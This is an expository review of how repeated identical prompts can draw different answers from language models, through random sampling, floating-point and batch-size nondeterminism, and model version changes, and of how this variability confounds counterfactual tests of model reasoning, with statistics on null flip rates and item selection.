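# Answer variability in repeated queries as a confound in tests of model reasoning

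## What does a counterfactual test assume, and why can an identical prompt get different answers?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. The text a user sends is called the prompt. A common way to check whether a model reasons from the facts in its prompt is a *counterfactual test*, which changes one of those facts, keeps the rest, and compares the model's answers before and after. Researchers use such tests to look for demographic bias in medical advice, for instance, or to check whether the reasoning a model writes down is related to its answer.

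For example, an insurance policy might require the policyholder to file any claim within 30 days of the loss. The *original prompt* contains the policy, a statement that the policyholder filed 40 days after the loss, and the question "Is it payable?" The *altered prompt* is identical except that 40 is replaced by 20. Together, the two prompts form one test *item*. On a plain reading, the first claim is late and the second is on time, so a model that bases its answers on the filing date should answer no to the original prompt and yes to the altered one.

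If the answer changes from "no" to "yes" when the filing date changes, the tester infers that the model used the date, since nothing else in the prompt changed. This inference assumes that the original prompt, sent twice, would have got "no" both times, which the tester never checked. A model that ignores the filing date and answers "yes" to this claim on three runs in ten will still produce a "no" followed by a "yes" in about one test in five (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). The tester cannot distinguish that model from one that used the date with a single pair of answers.

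An early study of this kind, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), took 11 tasks that models did well on and altered the conditions while keeping the reasoning procedure the same, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10, or chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Models did consistently worse under the altered conditions, which Wu and colleagues read as a sign that the models rely partly on narrow procedures that do not transfer. Their notation defines a model's answer as the one output with the highest probability given the prompt, which assumes that an answer can change only if the prompt does. This assumption probably had little effect on their findings, because they compared accuracy over whole sets of questions, where much of the run-to-run noise averages out. It would be a bigger problem for a tester who draws conclusions from individual items.

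Researchers still infer how models reason from the answers they give. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) changes a premise in questions such as whether 6 is divisible by 2. If a model recognises the change and works out its consequence, the paper concludes that the model has internalised the causal structure, "at least behaviorally". In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) state the usually implicit assumption that any difference between the two sets of outputs is an effect of the edited factor. Their main objection is that editing a premise also changes the wording of the prompt. But they also resample the unchanged prompt, and write that a real effect should probably exceed the variation among those samples. Some researchers screen for such variation by hand or by machine. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) filters its counterfactual experiments for reproducibility, partly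 to remove cases like a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit to the prompt.

### From tokens to an answer distribution

A model never picks an answer whole. The software splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $y_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each next token, the probability of token $i$ is

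$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next position.

If only two tokens are in contention and their logits differ by 1, the leading token has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and over 99.99% at 0.1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so in practice the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. People therefore often expect a model to be deterministic at temperature zero, because the same prompt should give the same logits and so the same top token at every step.

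Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning text before the answer, which can run to thousands of tokens. The probability of a given answer then depends on all the chains that could lead to it. For an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{c \,\to\, a}\ \prod_t p(c_t \mid x, c_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every possible text $c$ that ends in $a$, and the product multiplies the probabilities of its tokens one after another. These probabilities, taken over all possible answers to one fixed prompt, are the *answer distribution*. For the late insurance claim it might be 80% "no" and 20% "yes". A single run is one draw from it, and nobody can read the 80% off one draw. How much the answers differ when the prompt has not changed at all is the model's *baseline variability*, and a counterfactual test with one run per prompt silently sets it to zero.

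### Random draws, and what a long chain of thought does to them

At any temperature above zero, a model samples its output at random, which is enough to explain why an identical prompt can get different answers. Setting the temperature to zero would remove this source of variation, but many recent models don't allow it. In a study of legal multiple-choice questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rejects the temperature setting on Amazon's Bedrock service. Claude Opus 5 also rejects it, along with two related sampling controls, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which therefore ran its frontier models on the providers' default sampling.

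*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with models sitting a graduate economics exam, reviewed the providers' documentation on the temperature setting. OpenAI's reasoning models (the o-series and the GPT-5 family) do not support it, and a direct request that includes it returns an error. DeepSeek's reasoning model is more likely to mislead testers because its interface accepts the setting and then ignores it, so a tester could unknowingly report "temperature 0" for runs that sampled at random. Even when several providers offer a temperature control, the controls may not be equivalent. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) compared models from four provider interfaces, found no common and equivalent temperature setting among them, and instead ran every question ten times at the default settings.

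A random draw at one token often has only a local effect, but it can sometimes change the outcome. Whether a model writes "the claim was late" or "the claim came late" makes no difference to what follows. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, however, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled text at individual tokens across seven tasks and found many *forking tokens*, where a different draw leads to a very different outcome while a different draw at neighbouring positions does not. Some were punctuation marks.

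*Forking Fast* (2026) builds on that method. At each position in one fixed chain of reasoning, it samples multiple continuations from each possible next token and records their final answers. Weighting these answers by the probability of each next token gives a distribution over final answers at that position. The distribution tends to hold steady for long stretches and then change suddenly, sometimes after a single token. The paper cautions that with few continuations per position, an apparent sudden change can be sampling noise rather than a real change in the distribution.

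In the insurance case, a fork might come right after the model has written that the policy sets a limit of 30 days and that the policyholder took 40. If the next word is "so", the chain probably leads directly to a refusal. If it is "however", the chain may turn to whether the delay harmed the insurer, which makes "yes" a possible answer. The tester sees only the final answer and cannot tell that it depended on that one word.

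Longer chains give runs more chances to diverge. Two runs that agree on each next token 99% of the time have less than a 1% chance of still matching word for word after 500 tokens. Most of these divergences are harmless, since differently worded chains often reach the same answer. Still, Atil, Aykent and colleagues found in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) that longer outputs tended to agree less between runs, in both their text and their final answers. They tested five models, all old by now, without asking for a chain of thought. The finding is a correlation, and harder questions may well produce both longer and less stable answers, so it's weaker evidence for the mechanism than the resampling experiments are.

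### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Atil and colleagues ran the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero with a fixed random seed and still got different answers. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, then which token scores highest must be changing between runs.

The trouble begins with how computers add fractions. They store them with a limited number of digits and round each sum to fit, so the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in model serving. Just above 1, BF16 can represent only steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 rounds the total up to 1.0078. If 1 is added to 0.0016 first, the result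 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with finer steps, both orders give the same result.

A model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token. The errors are tiny and usually don't change which token is chosen, because the leading token is far ahead, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs of greedy decoding on the same question diverged at one word. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. They found that such narrow gaps are common in models that write long chains of thought. Across 12 combinations of hardware and settings, they measured a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems.

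The order of addition can vary even on the same machine with the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the usual explanation for this is mostly wrong. That explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads at once and adds up their results in whatever order they finish. But a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data gives the same result down to the last bit. The computations a model needs to produce a token normally contain no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

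An identical prompt can get different answers because the number of requests processed alongside it varies. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch* to use their hardware efficiently, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, organise their sums differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's row of numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each row into segments, gives them to different cores, and then adds the partial sums. Splitting changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The server would return exactly the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but an individual user cannot arrange that, so to them the server load is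 effectively random.

Other work fits the batch-size explanation, including some that favours the older one. The paper by Yuan and colleagues contains the sentence about threads that Thinking Machines Lab quotes as typical of the older explanation. But their experiments varied batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, none of which requires threads to finish in a random order. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the hosted models they tested, but a small Llama model gave deterministic outputs when they ran it on their own machines without the usual serving optimisations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts the batch-size explanation and uses it to build a deterministic mode for the serving software SGLang.

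Thinking Machines Lab also sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued Feynman's place of birth with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Only 8 runs split off there, so most of the variation must have arisen later. When the lab repeated the experiment with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

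That last step makes the causal case strong, at least for this model. But the test used only one prompt and counted different texts. Eighty different biographies of Feynman could all give the same answer to a question about him, so the count is weak evidence of how often an answer would change.

The fix makes models run more slowly. In the lab's own trial on a smaller model, a workload that took 26 seconds with the default software took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. A tester who queries a hosted model also can't choose which kernels the provider runs.

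Even perfect determinism would leave much of the tester's problem unsolved. A deterministic system answers "no" to the late claim every time, even when "no" and "yes" are nearly tied. Changing 40 to 20 then shifts every logit slightly, partly for reasons unrelated to the deadline, as almost any change of wording would. When the two answers are nearly tied, that slight shift can change the answer. Identical reruns show that the tester has removed the noise from the output, but not how close the model was to giving a different answer.

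### Where hardware noise matters

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs of the same prompt, rather than comparing finished texts. They ran open models from four companies, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, on four kinds of GPU. Each test prompt was a question from a general-knowledge benchmark, processed in a batch with 1 to 15 other questions. Over 50 runs per configuration, they recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. They stopped the comparison as soon as any run's text diverged, so that every probability they compared followed the same preceding text.

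Over the 50 runs, about 90% of the probabilities varied by no more than 0.01%, and only around 1% varied by 5% or more. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and large for those between 0.2 and 0.8 (0.1 to 0.9 in the paper's abstract). It grew with batch size but hardly differed between models or GPUs. A further comparison of four models from one family, ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, also found no clear effect of model size.

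Fu and colleagues found that the logits vary by about the same amount everywhere, but under the softmax formula, the same change in a logit moves some probabilities further than others. With two tokens in contention, the sensitivity is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of either one. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.16 at $p = 0.2$ or $0.8$, and less than 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the same rounding error moves an even split about 25 times as far as it moves a near certainty. Sensitivity changes smoothly with $p$, which may be why the paper can give the edges of the band in two ways.

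For the insurance claim, this means that rounding errors will not change the output if one token has nearly all the probability at every step. They could change it if two tokens are about equally likely at some step, even before the answer itself, such as an even split between "so" and "however" halfway through the chain of thought.

Fu and colleagues conclude that hardware noise can substantially affect text at temperatures above zero. Their measurements don't quite support this, since they measured probabilities and not texts, and there is a reason for doubt. If a token has a probability of 50%, two random draws already disagree half the time, and moving the probability to 52% in one of the runs doesn't change that rate. Hardware noise seems to matter more at temperature zero, where nothing else can vary, but there it can change the choice of token only when the top candidates are nearly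 tied. A probability in the middle range isn't enough. Among the limits they list is that every model ran on a single GPU, in BF16. The study offers no direct evidence about the much larger models that providers serve across many machines.

### Changes of model version or routing

Everything so far assumes that both runs used the same model, which is hard to verify with a hosted service. Providers let users request a model by a general name, or alias, and can later point that alias to a newer version. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* lists the full identifier of every model snapshot it used because several of the aliases are expected to move. *AgentCity* (2026), a study of governance among autonomous AI agents, fixes its model versions during an experiment and restarts the affected runs if a provider updates the model partway through. Fu and colleagues cite work on detecting whether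 a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Even if the model is unchanged, requests may run on different hardware, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a different type of GPU or an updated driver or software library can alter the low-level arithmetic.

These are mostly precautions. None of these works measures how often a hosted model changes without notice, so the size of this source of variability is unknown. It still deserves attention because, unlike most of the other sources, a new version replaces the answer distribution. Random draws only scatter answers within one distribution, and a tester who repeats the prompt often enough will see that scatter. If a tester runs the late claim fifty times on Monday, the provider changes the model on Wednesday, and the tester sends the altered prompts on Thursday, Monday's runs will give no hint of the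 change, and its effect will look like an effect of the filing date.

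## How is baseline variability measured, and how large is it?

A tester measures baseline variability by sending a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. A model asked ten times whether the late insurance claim is payable might answer "no" seven times and "yes" three times.

### Repeating a prompt

Each run needs a fresh session, because in a continuing conversation the model would see its earlier answer and might repeat it. The model version, the temperature and the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator puts before the user's text) have to stay the same. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of how models annotate ancient myths, ran each model ten times in new temporary chats and recorded the exact version and date of every run. If testers can't keep a setting constant, they should report that. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation,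 puts an asterisk on its temperature-zero results when they include models that do not accept that setting.

A counterfactual test should also interleave its original and altered prompts, ideally in random order, so that a change on the provider's side isn't mistaken for an effect of the altered premise. Yang and Wang (2026) report a possible example of such a change in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They gave models 30 mechanics problems, each made impossible by one altered value or assumption, such as a load that the beam could not carry, and counted how many each model rejected. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs, but only 12 in a new run about a day later with the same prompts and reported model identifier.

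Yang and Wang write that they cannot tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary more than the three earlier runs had shown. Independent random draws seem an unlikely explanation. If the true rejection rate were 75%, the average of all four runs, the number of rejections would have a mean of 22.5 and a standard deviation of at most 2.4. The later run had 12 rejections, more than four standard deviations below that mean, so something probably affected the whole run.

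The measured effect of a prompt change depends a lot on when the comparison run was done. In the same later period, Yang and Wang tried a prompt that let the model report a problem as "flawed", and Opus 5 rejected all 30. That was 18 more rejections than in the comparison run from that period, but only 1 to 7 more than in the earlier runs.

A tester can also check for drift directly. *Ask Again* (2026) sent the same queries repeatedly to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and compared the lists they returned, using about 480,000 pairs of answers from each service. Drift should make answers further apart in time less alike, but the correlation between time gap and similarity was below 0.01 in absolute value for all three services. Most sets of repeats took only a few minutes, so this is weak evidence about changes over days. The model label logged with each answer changed partway through 101 of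 the 1,200 sets of repeats, and Perplexity supplied no label.

### From texts to answers

Two runs can reach the same answer in different words, so comparing full texts can overstate how much the answers vary. The tester should compare the full texts and the *parsed answers* (the final answers extracted from those texts) separately. In *Ask Again*, at most 0.062% of pairs had the same full text. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite make 100 approve-or-remove decisions 1,000 times each. At temperature 0.1, none of the decisions changed, but by the paper's measure the reasoning behind half of them was moderately or highly unstable.

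The parser can also introduce flips, for example by reading "not payable" as "payable" in one run. Atil and colleagues warn that their answer extraction relied on many hard-coded rules. One check is that the rate of agreement on texts can never exceed the rate on answers, because identical texts must contain identical answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on one of their tasks, they report 97.2% agreement on texts and 95.6% on answers, so there must be a mistake in the parsing or the table.

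Some runs produce no usable answer, and studies need to log these too. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 100 mathematics questions 20 times each and returned an answer in only 1,306 of the 2,000 runs. It was right in 294, which is 15% of all runs or 23% of those with an answer. *Wrong and More Confident* lost 198 of its 45,600 planned responses to truncation and errors, and counted none of them as wrong answers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* kept invalid outputs on record instead of repeating the question until the model produced a valid one. Dropping failed runs without reporting them could make a model look more stable than it is, because long chains of thought are more likely to hit the length limit and are probably also less stable.

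### Five ways to summarise ten answers

Let $N$ be the number of runs and $n_a$ the number that gave answer $a$. For the insurance claim, $N = 10$, $n_{\text{no}} = 7$ and $n_{\text{yes}} = 3$.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the ten answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the commonest answer | $\max_a n_a / N$ | 0.70 |
| Pairwise disagreement | $1 - \dfrac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{N(N-1)}$ | 0.47 |
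| Entropy | $-\sum_a \dfrac{n_a}{N}\log_2 \dfrac{n_a}{N}$ | 0.88 bits |
| Total agreement (TARa@N for answers, TARr@N for texts) | share of items on which all $N$ runs match | 0 for both |
| Share of items that ever flip | $1 - \text{TARa@N}$ | 1 |

The share of runs that give the most common answer is the easiest measure to interpret, but it overstates consistency when there are few runs. With three runs and two possible answers, it can't fall below 67%. A model that is evenly split between "yes" and "no" would have an average share of 75% over three runs and 62% over ten. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Lai, Zhang and Nissim, 2025) uses this measure under the name "reasoning consistency", but applies it to reworded, reordered or translated versions of a question, so its values don't measure baseline variability.

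Pairwise disagreement is the most useful measure for a counterfactual test because it estimates how often two runs of the same prompt differ. If ten runs give seven "no" answers and three "yes" answers, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, a rate of 0.47. On average, this rate does not depend on the number of runs. But the pairs are not independent, since each run appears in nine of them. For one of its error estimates, *Same Feedback, Different Answer* therefore deletes one complete run at a time and recalculates.

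Entropy is 0 when all answers match and 1 bit when they split evenly between two options. It is useful when many answers are possible, but estimates from few runs tend to be too low.

Atil and colleagues introduced the two total agreement rates. Both are averages over a set of items, each scored 1 if all runs agree and 0 otherwise. They fall as the number of runs grows, because every extra run is another chance for disagreement. If a model answers "no" 80% of the time, three runs will all agree 52% of the time and ten runs only 11% of the time. TARa@3 from one study therefore can't be compared with TARa@10 from another. The share of items that ever flip also depends on the number of runs, but it rises as runs are added.

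### What next-token probabilities add

If a model gives its answer, "yes" or "no", as its first token, the tester may not need many runs. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so a single request gives the 70% and 30% directly.

These probabilities can also show that two options were nearly tied even when the model gave the same answer every time. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 1,273 questions three times. One model, JEV, chose the same option all three times on 98% of the questions, but the probability it gave to that option was unchanged on only 45%. The average change between two runs was about 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to change the answer only if two options are nearly tied.

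After a long chain of thought, the probability of the answer token is much less informative about variability, because it applies only to the chain the model wrote in that run. Suppose that in seven of ten chains the model concludes that the claim is late and then gives "no" a probability of 99%, while in the other three it concludes that the delay was harmless and gives "yes" 99%. The tester will see near certainty in every run, although the overall distribution is about 70% "no" and 30% "yes". To estimate that distribution, the tester would have to average over many chains, which means repeating the prompt anyway.

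Forcing the model to answer before it has finished reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) made models answer at successive points in their reasoning. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, the answer changed briefly and then reverted about three times per chain, so the probability would depend heavily on where the tester interrupted.

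### How many runs are enough?

If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, the share of $N$ independent runs that give this answer has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For $p = 0.8$ and $N = 10$, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so a model that answers "no" 80% of the time could easily produce seven or nine "no" answers in ten runs. The error falls to about 6 points with 40 runs and 4 points with 100.

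The formula fails when all the answers agree, because an observed share of 100% gives an error of zero. A better approach is to calculate how often the model could give a different answer without the tester seeing one. If each run has probability $q$ of giving a different answer, the chance that ten runs include none is $(1-q)^{10}$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches 26%. Ten identical answers are therefore compatible with a model that answers differently up to 26% of the time (a one-sided 95% bound). For three identical answers, the bound is 63%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 identical answers, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

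Even the most common answer to a question can change with more runs. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) took the most common of 16 answers to each question and then drew 16 more answers for 201 selected questions. The most common answer changed for 33 of those 201 questions.

Two runs per item can be enough to estimate the baseline variability of a whole set of items, though they give almost no information about any particular item. With 200 independent items and a true pairwise disagreement of 15%, for example, two runs per item give an average disagreement with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

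### Measurements on older and smaller models

Atil and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions, ten times each at temperature zero. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on 50% of college mathematics questions. The full text of its ten responses was not identical for any of the mathematics questions. Mixtral gave the same answer all ten times on 7% of them.

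In that study, Mixtral's accuracy on college mathematics differed by up to 15 points between runs. Its "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy on the same task were much further apart, at 75% and 3%. The first counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the second counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong, so individual runs may not have scored close to either.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran open models ten times on two multiple-choice benchmarks at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Most of the models had 2 to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all answers were cut off after three tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought. A model counted as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched. At temperature 0.3, small models were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions. Three larger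 models, listed in the paper as having 50 to 80 billion parameters, were consistent on 96% to 99% of questions in the one benchmark they were tested on.

Those shares are probably too high, because the paper treats nine matches out of ten as equivalent to a rate of 99%. A question on which the model gives its most common answer only 80% of the time would still have a 38% chance of passing that test.

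Total scores varied little in these trials. Llama-3-8B's accuracy at temperature 0.3 had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points over the ten runs, even though the model was consistent on only 53% of the questions. Changes from right to wrong on some questions roughly cancelled changes from wrong to right on others. A stable benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that the individual answers, which a counterfactual test depends on, are stable.

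Lowering the temperature made these models much more consistent. At temperature 1, Llama-3-8B was consistent on only 11% of questions. Other studies have found no such benefit. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran software agents ten times per configuration and found that temperature zero never reduced the variation in their scores and sometimes increased it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeated its test five times on ten hosted models. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at temperature zero, and its answers were no more consistent than those of the other nine, which offered no temperature control. This result comes from only one model, and the test concentrated on tasks at the edge of each model's ability, where near ties are likely. Length plausibly explains the difference between the studies, since the small models' answers were little more than a single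 letter, while agents work through a long series of steps.

### Measurements on current models

Several 2026 studies have repeated identical prompts on recent reasoning models, although usually only three times. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) asked models to classify 84 false scientific claims as correct, incorrect or lacking enough information. They varied the prompt and the evidence supplied, and recorded how often all three runs agreed. Depending on the condition, the runs agreed on 71% to 95% of claims for GPT-5 and 86% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.7. The paper's text reports 100% for Claude in both conditions that combined a detailed prompt with evidence, but the results table lists 97.6% for one of them. Ghafoor and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 for every model, but the GPT-5 family does not support that setting, so it may have had no effect on GPT-5. Consistent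 answers were not always accurate. In the condition where Claude's answers never varied, it labelled only 45% of the false claims as incorrect.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave models simulated financial data and asked them whether returns were predictable, yes or no. Across 40 samples with three runs each, two runs on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for the model it calls Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. The much smaller Qwen3-32B was far less consistent. All three of its runs agreed on 45% of the samples with no real effect and 15% of those with a weak one. Three coin tosses would all match about 25% of the time.

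Yang and Wang compared the models' ability on 25 solvable mechanics problems, with three runs each. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 in all three runs. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well models imitate particular users, ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three times. Their overall pass rates had a standard deviation of at most 2 points across runs, but two runs of the same model agreed on only 74% to 92% of individual tasks. Some of that disagreement comes from the simulated conversation partner and the judge model, which also varied between runs.

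These results are easier to compare as pairwise disagreement. When three runs with two possible outcomes don't all agree, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so pairwise disagreement is two-thirds of the share of items without full agreement. With more than two possible answers, pairwise disagreement is between two-thirds of that share and the full share.

| Study | Model | What the runs had to agree on | Pairwise disagreement |
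| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* | 13 models | chosen option | 0–8% |
| Ghafoor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | label for a claim | 0–14% |
| Ghafoor and colleagues | GPT-5 | label for a claim | 3–29% |
| *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* | Opus, Sol, Terra | yes or no | 12–20% |
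| *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* | Qwen3-32B | yes or no | 47% |
| Yang and Wang | GPT-6 Astra | solved or not | 0% |
| Yang and Wang | GPT-6 Sol | solved or not | 21% |
| *AgentPersonaBench* | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | passed or not | 8–26% |

Comparing only whether each run solved or passed a task can miss changed answers, because two different wrong answers count as agreement. Most of these test sets are also small, so the differences between models are rough estimates.

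*Wrong and More Confident* makes a broader comparison, in which 38 models answered each version of 60 economics problems five times. It measures consistency as $(5-a)/5$, where $a$ is the number of times the answer changed. This index averaged 0.86 to 0.88. If $a$ counts changes between consecutive runs, an answer differed from the previous one about one time in six.

Baseline variability depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model. Using the same detailed prompt, Ghafoor and colleagues found that GPT-5's three runs agreed on 73% of claims when it had the full scientific study and 95% when it had only selected passages. Open-ended questions can be far less stable. When *Same Feedback, Different Answer* asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the main themes in 1,000 pieces of customer feedback, on average fewer than a quarter of the themes in two runs matched. Testers therefore can't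 safely rely on a figure from another study and need to measure baseline variability on their own items and prompts.

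## How does this variation come to look like a change in reasoning?

Testers mistake baseline variability for a change in reasoning when they send each prompt once and attribute every changed answer to the altered premise. Some of those answers would also have changed if the tester had repeated the original prompt, and how many depends on how the model's answers to that prompt are distributed.

### The null flip rate

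Suppose that altering the premise does nothing, so the original and altered prompts have the same answer distribution. If answer $a$ has probability $p_a$, two independent runs both give it with probability $p_a^2$. Adding this up over all the answers gives the chance that the runs match. In every other case there is a *flip*, a difference between the answers of two compared runs. The *null flip rate*, which is the flip rate to expect if the alteration had no effect at all, is therefore

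$$1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

With two possible answers, of probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, this simplifies to $2p(1-p)$. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time gives different answers in 9.5% of pairs of runs. That is nearly twice its 5% rate of unusual answers, because either run can produce the unusual answer. The rate of disagreement is 32% at $p = 0.8$ and peaks at 50% when the two answers are equally likely. The share of pairs that disagree among repeated runs of one prompt estimates this rate.

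The null flip rate for a set of items is the average of the items' own rates. Suppose 80 of 100 items always get the same answer and the other 20 split 60/40. Each of those 20 flips with probability 0.48, so the tester should expect 9.6 flips, a rate of 9.6%, from an alteration that has no effect. The standard deviation is 2.2 flips, so 6 or 13 flips would be unremarkable. Applying the formula to the average share of the most common answer (92%) would give 14.7%, which is too high because the variation is concentrated in a few items.

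That concentration can also make a false finding seem to replicate. If the tester runs the whole test again, about 4.6 of the 9.6 flipped items will flip a second time. If flips were scattered at random over all 100 items, only about one would flip again. The repeated flips occur only because the answers to those items are close to tied, but the tester might conclude that the model uses the premise on them.

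### Choosing items by a single run

Testers often alter only the items that a model answered correctly, since an answer that was already wrong can't show whether the alteration caused an error. If they judge correctness from one run, accuracy will fall even when the alteration has no effect.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly. It gets about 80 right, and the tester keeps only those, so accuracy on the original prompts is 100% by construction. On the altered prompts, the model is still right 80% of the time, so it gets about 64 of the 80 right and its accuracy appears to fall by 20 percentage points. Accuracy on the 20 discarded items would appear to rise, from none correct to about 16, so the model would still get about 80 of the original 100 items right.

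When items differ in difficulty, the expected fall is the average of $p(1-p)$ divided by the average of $p$, where $p$ is now each item's chance of a correct answer. If the 80 stable items above are always right and the other 20 are right 60% of the time, accuracy on the selected items falls by 5.2 points, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

Retesting only the items that the model got wrong can make a useless change look helpful. Suppose the model has probability $p = 0.8$ of answering each item correctly on any one query. If the tester adds a useless hint to 20 items that it got wrong, about 16 of them will come out right, and the hint will seem to have fixed 80% of the errors.

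Work on whether models back down when a user challenges them uses a similar split. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports separately how often a model changes a correct first answer and how often it changes a wrong one. If there are two possible answers and the model picks the correct one with probability $p = 0.8$ each time, independent redraws would change 20% of correct first answers and 80% of wrong ones. The model would then look as if it backs down mainly when it is wrong.

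A second answer in the same conversation shouldn't be compared with independent redraws, though, because the model's first answer is part of its input. Huang and Zhang (*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 2026) asked recent models to judge short moral scenarios. They sampled 21 answers per scenario to find each model's majority answer, then replayed conversations with and without a line of pushback from the user. Without pushback, models changed their answers far less often than they would have if each answer were an independent redraw.

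Huang and Zhang also replayed conversations that contained one of the model's own minority answers. A fairly confident opposing opinion from the user then made nine of ten models return to their majority answer more often, by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points. The models returned almost regardless of what the user wrote. Huang and Zhang conclude that a flip rate measured on minority answers mostly reflects regression toward the model's own distribution rather than deference to the user.

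Tests that use hints need a similar comparison. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a sentence citing an authority pulls models toward a particular wrong option. It runs every item with and without the sentence and calculates the difference in how often models choose that option, because models favour early options and would sometimes choose the named option anyway. It also decides which items are eligible before running any model, so chance variation in answers can't affect the selection.

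Selecting the items that changed most creates the same problem as selecting those first answered correctly. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions and measured the average fall in accuracy among the 10% of questions whose accuracy fell most. They note that this figure would tend to be positive even if the strings had no effect. With 20 runs in each condition, as in their main experiment, an unaffected question at $p = 0.8$ would still appear to rise or fall by about 10 points on average.

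Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise by simulating an experiment in which both conditions come from the runs without added text. They then subtract that estimate. To check further, they use some runs to rank the questions and others to measure the fall. When they tested whether questions with uncertain answers move more, the association was strong if the same runs were used to measure both uncertainty and movement, but the rank correlation was only 0.21 if separate runs were used.

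### Real effects that noise hides

Noise can also make a premise that matters look irrelevant. Let $p$ be the probability of the usual answer to the original prompt and $q$ the probability of that same answer to the altered one. Two single runs then differ with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

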